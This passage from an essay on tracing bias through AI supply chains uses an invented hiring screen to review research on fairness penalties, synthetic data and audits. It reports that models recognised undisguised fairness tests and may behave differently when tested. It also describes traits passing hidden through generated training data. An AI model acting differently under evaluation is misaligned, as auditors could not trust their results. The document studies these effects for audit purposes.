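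Hopkins and colleagues then tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The models had to recognise the kind of bird, and the background played the part of the sensitive attribute. Water birds on water made up 40% of the pictures and each of the other three combinations 20%, so the background was a tempting but unfair clue. Both upstream and downstream, training minimised

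prediction error + α × unfairness

with α running from 0, which ignores fairness, to 25.6. The researchers used three definitions of fairness and trained more than 10,000 models in all.

Stronger upstream penalties worsened the combinations of accuracy and fairness that a downstream developer could reach. The upstream definition of fairness mattered more than the downstream developer's own, and matching the two made no consistent difference. The experiments used bird pictures and a fairly small model, and adaptation changed only the model's last layer, so a customer who retrains every layer may have more freedom. Hopkins and colleagues warn against reading the result as a case against upstream fairness, since they expect other upstream choices, including doing nothing, to have downstream effects too.

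If the same holds for language models, the hiring vendor could find that it loses a surprising amount of accuracy with every step towards equal rates for women and men, and it would probably blame its own CVs. If the foundation model's card stated the fairness constraint and its strength, the vendor could see another possible explanation. This would also help the haulage firm, which might otherwise assume that a fairness result for the foundation model still held for the screen.

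### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers increasingly train models on material that other models produced. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that such material can pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw away every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

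Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests with wolves, the original model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers, while a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves did so in 50.4%. When they removed the standard system prompt used in training, the student's rate fell to 12.9%. The effect also vanished when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves those weights unchanged and trains a small add-on.

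Early results also suggested that the teacher and student models had to start from the same weights. The proposed reason is that training a student to match its teacher's number outputs moves it towards the teacher overall, so it picks up some of the teacher's other behaviours too. If shared starting weights were strictly necessary, a developer could avoid the problem by buying its data from a company whose models are unrelated to its own.

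Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning can occur even when the teacher and student models have different starting weights. They used small models whose starting weights, training data, size and design they could vary separately. When teacher and student were copies of one Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in the comparison group did, and the median rise in probability among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Transfer also occurred between models of different designs, and in one small model when the researchers trained all the weights, contrary to what Nief and colleagues had found in larger models. The effect is thus much stronger between closely related models,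 but using unrelated models does not guarantee that it won't occur.

To find what in the teacher's lists transmitted its favourite animal, Tang and colleagues then replaced the lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These new lists, in which no reader would suspect a favourite animal, still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

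Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of existing text. The students' preference for the teacher's favorite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of that animal. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that such models can pass on preferences about facial attributes through numerical labels for an unrelated task. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that social stereotypes grew stronger in three families of models after training on harmless-looking generated text.

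A trait can persist through successive models when each is trained on the previous one's output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains of ten models, each a fresh copy of the same original trained on numbers its predecessor generated. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the next model in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%, while the untreated original never did in 300 answers. The team picked two of its three chains because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so these rates are not typical values. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth models never mentioned owls, although their internal activity still showed a shift in the owl-loving direction, so testing their answers only without that prompt would have missed the trait.

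These results support recording which model produced a dataset. Reading the data will often not reveal the traits it passes on, and those traits depend on both the generating model and its prompts, according to *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026). The record also helps when searching the text for bias. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the words that reveal a bias appear to vary with the model that wrote the dataset. A useful record would name the generating model and its version, the prompt and the filters. It would also link to the same information for any generated data that model had learned from, since a trait can be passed on through several steps.

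Suppose the hiring vendor supplements its data with 5,000 synthetic CVs written by a model whose system prompt praises continuous experience. None of these experiments shows that a penalty for employment gaps would pass to the screening model this way, and most involve animals and fairly small models. But recording the generating model and its system prompt takes a minute, and that information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

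### Whether data is the main cause

Suresh and Guttag use two invented projects to dispute a view held by many people in the field, that biased systems are simply the result of biased data. If that view were right, records of the other stages might not be worth keeping. In the first project, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. In the second, a colleague finds that his model for hiring laboratory technicians rates women as less suitable. He adds many more women's CVs but sees no change, because his labels are human ratings and the new CVs have the same kind of rating as the old.

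This only half answers the objection, because both faults do lie in the data. But it shows that "the data" covers several steps with different faults. Counting women would expose the shortage in the medical records but would not help the hiring team assess its raters.

Experiments that hold the training data fixed answer the objection more directly. Neumann and colleagues changed the descriptions by changing a prompt. Hopkins and colleagues changed a penalty in upstream training, which changed the accuracy and fairness a customer could achieve. Neither result shows how often real biases begin outside the data. Suresh and Guttag chose their cases to illustrate categories, so their list of seven is not evidence that all seven are equally common. The people who blame data may well be right about most cases.

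That would be a good reason to document data in the most detail, but not to drop the other records, because an investigator cannot know beforehand which biases are the exceptions. The later records are also easier to keep, since a system prompt is at most a few pages of text and a cut-off is a single number.

Synthetic data makes the stages harder to separate. The vendor's training data includes synthetic CVs that another company's model generated under someone's system prompt. A fault that the vendor correctly traces to its data may have begun with a sentence in that prompt, written two companies back in the supply chain.

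## What each organisation in the chain can see

In the invented case, the vendor bought its synthetic CVs from a data company. Suppose the data company hired a contractor to generate them, and the contractor wrote the prompt that praises continuous experience. The vendor has no contract with the contractor and may not know it exists. Cases like this are the basis for the argument's second premise, that several organisations hold the information about an AI system and each holds only a part.

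### The accountability horizon

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* represents the supply chain as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an organisation, and most arrows run from a supplier to whoever receives its models, data, chips or money. In the hiring case, one path runs from the contractor through the data company and the vendor to the haulage firm, and another arrow runs from the model company to the vendor. If the firm sends its hiring decisions back to the vendor for next year's training, the arrows form a loop, and the firm is both the vendor's customer and its supplier. Longer loops are harder to notice. For example, applicants may write their CVs with the model company's chatbot and post them online, where the company collects text for its next model.

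Hopkins and colleagues measure an organisation's view by how many arrows back it can see. A vendor that can see one arrow back knows about the data company and the model company, but not that the contractor used the same foundation model to write the CVs. If the model marks down CVs with employment gaps and the synthetic CVs show the same pattern, the vendor may think two independent sources agree, when both came from one model.

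Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what an organisation can see along the supply chain. They warn that it may know little about organisations even one or two steps away. Philosophers and lawyers have long discussed the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a result that nobody can say who is responsible. Those discussions usually concerned people inside one organisation, or a company that built other firms' components into its own product. In an AI supply chain, however, each company often keeps control of its component and runs it on its own servers, so customers only send data and receive an answer. For instance, some universities bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. A student wrongly flagged by the software would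 complain to the university, which had no direct view of Amazon's model.

Organisations also have a limited view downstream. Cobbe and colleagues report that providers of such services do little or nothing to check who their customers are or what they intend, and that they use standard contracts, at least with smaller clients. These contracts can also shift liability to a party that cannot see the fault. The links in the chain also keep changing, so a list of suppliers that was complete when the haulage firm bought its screen may soon be out of date.

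*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses an AI system may not learn of a risk: a supplier may keep it confidential, a supplier may not know that it has created the risk, or the risk may come from a combination of components and appear only in use. A duty on suppliers to disclose what they know would help only in the first case, because in the other two somebody still has to investigate to find the risk.

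The table sets out what each party to the hiring screen would probably know if nobody asked any questions.

| Party | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | The foundation model's training text, filters, tests and updates | That the model screens CVs, and how applicants fare |
| Contractor | The prompt and the model behind the synthetic CVs | What the CVs will train |
| Data company | What it ordered and who bought it | The contractor's prompt |
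| Earlier customers' recruiters | Why they turned people down | That their decisions became labels |
| Vendor | The CVs, the labels, its own training and tests, its own system prompt | The recruiters' reasons, the contractor's prompt, the model company's text, and what customers do with the scores |
| Haulage firm | Its applicants, their scores, the cut-off and the rejections | What the labels were, and whether an update has changed the scores |
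| Applicant | Her career, the reason for her gap, and the rejection | Her score, the cut-off, the vendor's name, and how others fared |

To explain the woman's rejection fully, an investigator would need to know the recruiters' habits, the vendor's choice of labels and the firm's cut-off, and no single party knows all three. Similarly, Neumann and colleagues point out that each company sees only the system prompt it wrote. Some of the gaps are easy to close, however. The haulage firm could ask what the labels were before signing the contract, as a careful buyer would. The premise is therefore more convincing as a description of what organisations know by default than as a claim about what they could find out.

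### A map drawn from public documents

An outsider could try to see more of the chain by mapping the relationships between organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, published in November 2026, began with 36 developers of foundation models. For every month from November 2022, a program searched Google for news of each developer's partnerships, deals and investments and downloaded the pages it could reach. A language model then extracted who supplied what to whom, and recorded the passage that supported each claim.

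By the end of October 2026 the collection held over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 actors, most of them companies. For its analysis, the team dropped actors that appeared fewer than three times, which left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. It also checked 50 relationships by hand. Forty-five were correct on every point. Four had sources that nobody could still check, and the program had marked the remaining one as proposed when it was already in place.

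The links are highly concentrated. Among 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected tenth account for 80% of the total strength of those ties. The team also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's share of the links. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration. Links involving AI models are spread across 1,204 companies but are as concentrated as if about 28 companies had equal shares. For chips and computing power, the links are spread across 740 companies but are as concentrated as if about 18 had equal shares. These figures count reported links, not money, and the search was bound to find many links to large model developers because it started from them.

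The map shows 852 organisations that OpenAI's products and services reach in two steps. If the map is roughly right, one developer's disclosure can inform a great many chains. Concentration also means that a small vendor that wants to know what is in the training text can hardly threaten to leave, because there are few comparable suppliers.

Public documents omit private deals, and press releases can overstate the deals they announce. The search mostly covered English sources without a paywall. About 80% of the links in any month are supported by only one document. Even heavily covered deals can be unclear, as in February 2026, when 31 documents described NVIDIA's investment in OpenAI, but one reported a plan for up to $100 billion and another a deal for roughly $20 billion.

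A more serious limitation for the rejected applicant is that the map covers other companies less fully than the large developers. A haulage firm's purchase of a hiring screen rarely makes the news. Even where the map records that a vendor uses a certain company's model, it does not usually give the version, the system prompt or the labels. An investigator can use the map to find out whom to ask, but the answers are in the companies' own records.

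### Explanations passed from one company to the next

Suppose the law requires the haulage firm to explain its rejections. The firm cannot inspect its suppliers' software, so it asks each supplier to explain its own part and combines the answers. Hopkins and colleagues proved a limit on how much error can build up when a firm combines explanations this way.

They consider explanations that state how much a model's output changes when each input changes slightly. Imagine a version of the hiring screen in which one company's program reads the CV and rates how continuous the career is, and another company's program turns that rating into a score. The reading program takes 2 points off the rating for each year of a gap, and the scoring program takes 2 points off the score for each rating point lost. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 4 points a year, or 8 for a two-year gap. The companies estimate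 their figures by trying out small variations, so the figures are never exact. If both arrive at 2.2, the firm will tell the applicant that each year cost her

2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84 points

which is 21% too much, although each supplier was only 10% out.

The theorem covers a straight line of d companies. Let A be the expected squared error in the explanation from the company furthest upstream. By the time the combined explanation reaches the last company,

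expected squared error ≤ C₃^(d−1) × A + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

The part with A is the original error, which each further company may multiply. The rest is the error that the later companies add, and it is zero when there is only one company. The constants are

C₃ = C₁ + kσ² and C₄ = C₂kσ²

where σ² is the variance of each company's errors and k is the number of figures each model passes on. C₁ limits how strongly any one model can react to its inputs, and C₂ limits the size of the explanations that companies receive.

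With the invented values C₃ = 2, C₄ = 0.1 and A = 0.1, the bound is

- one company: 0.1
- two companies: 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3
- four companies: 8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 1.5

so a chain of four allows fifteen times the error of a single company.

The proof assumes that each company's errors are random, average out to zero, have the same variance and do not depend on anything upstream. It also assumes that the models respond smoothly to small changes near the case in question, and the result is exact only as those changes approach zero. A supplier that slanted its explanation to protect itself would violate the assumption that errors average out to zero.

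The growth is exponential only if C₃ is greater than 1. With C₃ = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the bound would never reach 0.2, however long the chain. Hopkins and colleagues show that some chains reach the bound, but they did not measure C₃ in a commercial chain. They also give an example in which every model copies its input. All inputs then matter equally, yet the combined explanation increasingly ranks some above others as the chain grows.

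The researchers then ran a simulation with small neural networks and artificial data. They arranged the networks in trees, so that a model could receive the outputs of several others. They compared two explanations of each final decision, one from probing the whole system at once and one from combining the explanations of the separate models. The two explanations differed more in direction as the trees became deeper and wider.

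They also calculated how much a person following each explanation would have to change before the decision flipped. The change was consistently larger with the combined explanation. An applicant who relied on it might therefore spend a year on a qualification when a smaller change to her CV would have been enough. The networks were far simpler than a commercial hiring screen, so the direction of this result is more informative than its size.

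The haulage firm can avoid this problem if it can submit altered CVs to the whole screen, because it then needs no explanation from any supplier. A full explanation of this kind takes hundreds or thousands of trials, and Hopkins and colleagues assume that most companies would avoid the expense. But a single pair of CVs would show how much the gap counted against this applicant. The theorem is a good reason to let somebody test the system from end to end instead of relying on relayed explanations, but it does not show that this applicant needs every supplier's records.

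### What model developers publish

The model company supplies the part of the screen that the vendor is least able to examine. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 foundation model developers on 100 items of information, giving one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. It appeared in December 2025 and seems to be the latest edition. It covers models that were current in mid-2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which newer ones have since replaced.

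On average, the companies earned 9.2 of the 34 points (27%) for the data, labour and computing power that went into the model, 13.8 of 30 (46%) for the model itself, and 17.8 of 36 (49%) for its distribution and use. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest mark in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each. The top three companies averaged 78 points overall, the next seven 36 and the last three 15. The table gives each company's share of the available points on four topics.

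| Company | How it acquired its data | What the data contains | How much and for what people use the model | Which uses it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | 100% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
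| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average | 31% | 15% | 25% | 69% |

Most developers publish what customers may do with a model but very little about what went into it. A vendor checking whether its foundation model had learned to penalise employment gaps would most need the index's data columns, which are usually nearly empty. The vendor might learn more under a confidential contract, but the index does not count information shared that way.

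Model companies say little about how their models are used partly because they don't know. IBM and Writer stated that deployers don't give them information about how intensively and for what purposes people use their models, so the haulage firm and the model company each have a limited view of the other.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. Others may find it harder, since IBM sells mainly to other businesses and put the cost of a model in the same family at about $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading system costs. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that heavy investment may lead developers to treat their computing resources as a trade secret. But Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation in disclosure to choice, because companies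 under similar pressures disclose very different amounts.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but companies did not necessarily become that much less open. Only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the revised ones were stricter. The 2025 edition also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32, and without them the average would have been about 49. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of invited companies that agreed to prepare their own reports fell from 74% to 30%, which may also have lowered scores.

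Some of the decline in disclosure was real. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not for its 2025 model. The low scores on training data are better evidence of poor transparency than the fall in scores, since developers did badly on that subject in all three editions.

### What "the full chain" can reasonably require

No one will ever see the whole network, because it contains thousands of organisations and many loops, and it changes every month. A critic could conclude that transparency across the full chain is impossible, and that the second premise therefore defeats the argument it is meant to support.

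But a complaint usually concerns one decision, made by one version of a system on one day, and the full chain behind that decision includes only what contributed to it. Dating each version also removes the loops, because no version can help to train itself. If the haulage firm's decisions in 2026 help train the screen for 2027, the chain runs back from the 2027 version through those decisions to the 2026 version and then to older data.

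Such a path can still be impractically long, since millions of people wrote the text that the foundation model learned from. The Foundation Model Transparency Index limits the task in two useful ways. It asks for only the five largest sources of each kind of data, and it generally gives a developer credit for stating that it lacks a fact and naming the organisation that has it. The limit on sources carries some risk, because 5,000 synthetic CVs could do harm without ranking among the five largest. Naming the organisation that holds a missing fact takes little effort and shows the investigator where to look next.

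On this reading, each organisation would keep records of its own stage and of exactly which version of each component it received and from whom, and would answer requests from people entitled to ask. Nobody needs to see everything, as long as an investigator can follow the chain one link at a time. In the applicant's case, the haulage firm would name the vendor and the version of the screen. The vendor would identify its labels, the customers they came from and the data company. The data company would name the contractor, and the contractor would produce its prompt.

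The investigator could not trace the path from the finished screen alone. Hopkins and colleagues compare the parts of an AI supply chain to the ingredients of a blended soup, which are hard to separate. The records would also show that the vendor's two apparently independent sources were the same, because the vendor's and the contractor's records would both list the same foundation model.

The path is also easy to break. If the contractor has closed down or kept no copy of its prompt, the investigator can establish that a model wrote the synthetic CVs but not what instructions the model received, unless the vendor asked for the prompt when it bought the CVs.

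## Detecting bias from outside and from inside

An investigator who cannot get the contractor's prompt may still be able to test the finished screen. This is the strongest objection to the argument's third premise, that nobody can reliably detect bias without information about the stages. Researchers have found serious biases with output-only access, meaning they could only submit inputs to a system and see its answers.

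### Faces from six parliaments

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label the face in a photograph as female or male. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold access to these programs online, so the researchers could send in pictures as any customer would. The companies' documentation did not describe the training data or report accuracy on any standard test.

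Because the usual benchmarks contained so few dark-skinned women, the researchers built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three people labelled each portrait for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set.

The programs' overall error rates in spring 2017 ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%. The table gives the rates by group, along with some results from August 2018, when Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

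| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% | 0.3% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the differences in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the South African members of parliament separately, because their portraits were of consistent quality and the group included many people of each skin type. In this group, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

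All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Amazon and Kairos, which the 2017 test had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women in August 2018. The difference suggests that publicity helped, but nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's programs earlier, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The three companies' new versions may also have improved more on these portraits than on other faces.

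Outside testing also showed that an error rate IBM had published was flattering. IBM reported a rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the follow-up found 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%.

### Names on CVs

The usual way to test a language model for bias from outside comes from labour economics. A tester writes two applications that are identical except for names suggesting different groups, and compares the model's decisions.

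Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 such pairs each, using about 6,000 real US job advertisements. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Only pairs that receive different answers affect the result. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, the applicant with a distinctively White name alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and the applicant with a distinctively Black name alone did in 443:

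(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

An earlier field experiment, which sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The claim that bias reversed between generations rests on a single old model, but that does not weaken the results for the newer ones.

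Finding gaps this small takes thousands of applications, which a language model can process cheaply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives this as a reason why AI systems suit output-only audits. It also says the results are sure to match the system's behavior in practice, a claim that more recent evidence makes doubtful.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five current models to rank sets of four applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. The models ranked the four equally every time. When the researchers asked the models afterwards what such a request was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect identical content. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications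 of differing quality, only 2% of answers mentioned a fairness test. An undisguised test may therefore measure how a model behaves when it is being tested for bias.

None of the study's 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. In hiring, the data could exclude a ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 places, but in lending and medical care, penalties of up to about 0.13 and 0.23 places could have gone undetected. Appearing first in the list improved a ranking by 0.11 places, which was about as large as, or larger than, any demographic effect the researchers measured. These results are hard to compare with those of Gao and colleagues because the two audits share only one model and used different ways of asking for decisions.

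### What the outside tester misses

Changing only the names on test CVs would probably reveal no bias in the haulage firm's hiring screen. Suppose the screen ignores names but takes four points off for each year out of work. Two CVs with the same two-year gap would each lose eight points, whether the name was Sarah or Simon, so the tester would find no difference. Among the firm's real applicants, women would still lose more points on average because more of them have gaps.

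Names are also only one sign of a person's background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and in which the prose of CVs still revealed demographic identity after researchers removed identifying details. A test that puts two different names on the same invented text cannot detect either effect.

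Rare cases are difficult to find by trial and error. Suppose the screen misreads CVs that list military service abroad, and one CV in 10,000 does so. A tester who tries 1,000 typical CVs has only a small chance of including even one:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

A tester who already suspected the fault could expose it with a single pair of inputs. Output-only access is therefore much better for checking suspected faults than for discovering ones nobody suspects.

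The deployer's settings cause another problem. Gao and colleagues used the same system prompt for every model, but a hiring vendor would write a different one. A tester who asks the system for its prompt may not get it. Neumann and colleagues point out that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service has suggested a prompt telling the model to decline such requests because its rules are "confidential and permanent". Even a tester who received accurate scores from the screen would need the haulage firm's cut-off to work out who gets rejected. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore warn that their results do not certify any deployed system.

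Often the tester cannot query the system. The vendor sells its screen only to employers. A researcher could send the haulage firm invented applications, but several hundred candidates for one dispatch office would soon attract attention. The researcher also couldn't tell from the replies whether the screen or the firm's staff had made each decision.

### Levels of access for auditors

Laws and proposals that call for audits often don't specify how much the auditor may see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish four main kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Black-box access is the same as output-only access, and the other three are forms of inside access. The right-hand column applies them to the hiring screen.

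| Access | What the auditor receives | What it adds to the detection of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Differences between groups or paired CVs that the auditor thought to compare |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each answer | Leanings too weak to change the answer, such as a "yes" at 95% for one applicant and at 55% for another |
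| White-box | The weights and internal activity, and permission to retrain the model | A directed search for inputs that cause failures, and signs that the model registers a trait the CV never states |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents, the developer's own test results and details of deployment | Reasons to suspect particular biases, and knowledge of whom the system affects |

White-box access could help auditors rule out a bias. Black-box tests do this poorly because they cover a tiny share of possible inputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor could train a simple program to predict from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no such program succeeded, the model would be unlikely to treat the two groups differently. An auditor could also check whether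 the hiring screen's internal activity reveals an applicant's sex. A positive result would prove less, since a model can represent a trait without using it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

Outside-the-box information probably adds more for this screen. Learning that an unrepresentative group of people supplied a system's training judgments suggests to an auditor which social biases to test for. If a datasheet stated that the vendor's labels were recruiters' decisions, an auditor would ask what those recruiters disliked, and employment gaps would be an early guess. The auditor could not read the source of the labels from the weights, which also do not include the haulage firm's cut-off or its list of applicants.

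However, documents cannot replace testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself. An auditor who had read every datasheet but never run the screen might suspect bias but could not confirm it.

### Twenty employers and one screen

Some biases are invisible even to an organisation with complete records of its own decisions. Suppose an employer uses the screen on 50 applicants from group A and 50 from group B. It selects 15 from group A (30%) and 9 from group B (18%), so the selection-rate ratio is 0.60. That is well below the four-fifths rule of thumb, but the numbers are small. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error, which is the typical size of gap that chance alone would produce. The overall selection rate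 is 24%, so

standard error = √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.085

z = (0.30 − 0.18) ÷ 0.085 ≈ 1.4

By convention, a z of about 2 or more counts as evidence of a real difference. A gap as large as the employer's would arise by chance about one time in six, so the employer could reasonably conclude that it had found nothing.

Now suppose the vendor has twenty such customers with identical results. Together they select 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 180 of 1,000 from group B. The ratio is still 0.60, but

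standard error = √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.019

z = 0.12 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 6.3

Chance would produce such a gap less than once in a billion times. Each of the twenty employers has read its own figures correctly, but only someone who can combine all twenty sets, normally the vendor or a regulator, can see the disparity.

Adding up results from different employers can also create a disparity that exists at none of them. Suppose a warehouse selects 40% of applicants from both groups and a bank selects 10% from both. If 80 people from group A and 20 from group B apply to the warehouse, and 20 from group A and 80 from group B apply to the bank, the combined totals are 34 of 100 selected from group A and 16 of 100 from group B. Group B's selection rate is then 0.47 times group A's. An analyst should therefore compare the groups within each employer before combining the results. This makes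 no difference in the example of the twenty employers, because they all had the same numbers of applicants and the same selection rates.

A more awkward problem is that one person may apply to several employers. If the same hundred people applied to all twenty and got the same result each time, the 2,000 decisions would contain no more information about the groups than the first hundred, and z would fall back to 1.4. According to *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a few large vendors dominate CV screening, so this is a realistic worry.

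*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used the first dataset that tracks applicants' real algorithmic results across several employers. Applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to more often than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An applicant would need to send 25 applications instead of 10 to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. The 83,000 applications in the earlier field experiment showed no such pattern. No single employer could have discovered the pattern, and according to the study, access to data is the limit on this kind of research.

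### Knowing who belongs to which group

All these counts require knowing each person's group. Outside testers can assign a group to an invented applicant or, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, label photographs of public figures. An employer has to ask real applicants for their group or guess it.

Guessing tends to hide disparities. Suppose the employer in the example guesses group membership from names and gets 20% of each group wrong, with mistakes unrelated to who was selected. The apparent selection rates become

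group A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 18% = 27.6%

group B: 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 30% = 20.4%

and the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.74 although nothing about the decisions has changed.

Asking raises a legal difficulty. European data protection law allows organisations to process "special categories" of personal data only under certain exceptions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an annotated copy of the relevant provision, lists these categories as race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, trade union membership, genetics, health, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometrics used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so a firm faces only the ordinary rules when it compares women with men, but stricter ones when it compares ethnic groups, or disabled and non-disabled applicants.

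The EU AI Act's exception for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for and correct bias originally covered only providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems, a legal class that includes recruitment tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, on the grounds that deployers' actions can also cause bias. A European haulage firm that screens applicants with a recruitment tool may therefore now use data on ethnicity to test its own use of the tool for bias, but it does not have to.

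The use must be strictly necessary, a limit that the EU's data protection bodies had asked lawmakers to keep, as the National Law Review reports. Six further conditions apply:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes
- only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties and documented controls
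- no other party receives or can access the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The condition about other data would probably rule out collecting ethnicity just to check how the screen responds to names, because a firm can test that with invented CVs. The firm has a better case for using real data to measure how the screen affects actual applicants, since invented CVs cannot show this.

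Because this exception bans sharing, twenty employers could not use it to pool their applicants' ethnicity data with the vendor. They could probably send totals, since the ban covers personal data and the calculation needs only four numbers from each employer, though totals for very small groups might identify someone. The vendor also could not tell from totals whether 2,000 applications came from 2,000 people or from the same 100.

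### Which biases need inside access

A tester can detect bias from outputs alone if they can query the relevant system, write the suspected trait into an input, and run enough cases to measure the effect. The face programs met all three conditions. The hiring screen would too if the vendor or the firm let a tester submit two versions of a CV, and they could then detect its penalty for employment gaps without the training data or the weights. The premise is therefore false as a general statement.

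It holds much better for disparities among real applicants. Whether the haulage firm rejects more women than men depends on who applied and what cut-off it used, and only its records contain both. Telling whether a gap at one small employer is more than chance may require other employers' records. The information needed to detect these biases comes mainly from the last stages of the chain, and access to the foundation model would not provide it.

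Information about the earlier stages helps auditors detect bias more often than they strictly need it. It gives them reasons to test for faults they would otherwise find only by luck, such as a penalty that affects one CV in 10,000. Lacking it matters most when a company wants to claim that its system has no bias, because a tester who has found nothing may not have tried the right CV.

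## Finding the cause of a bias and repairing it

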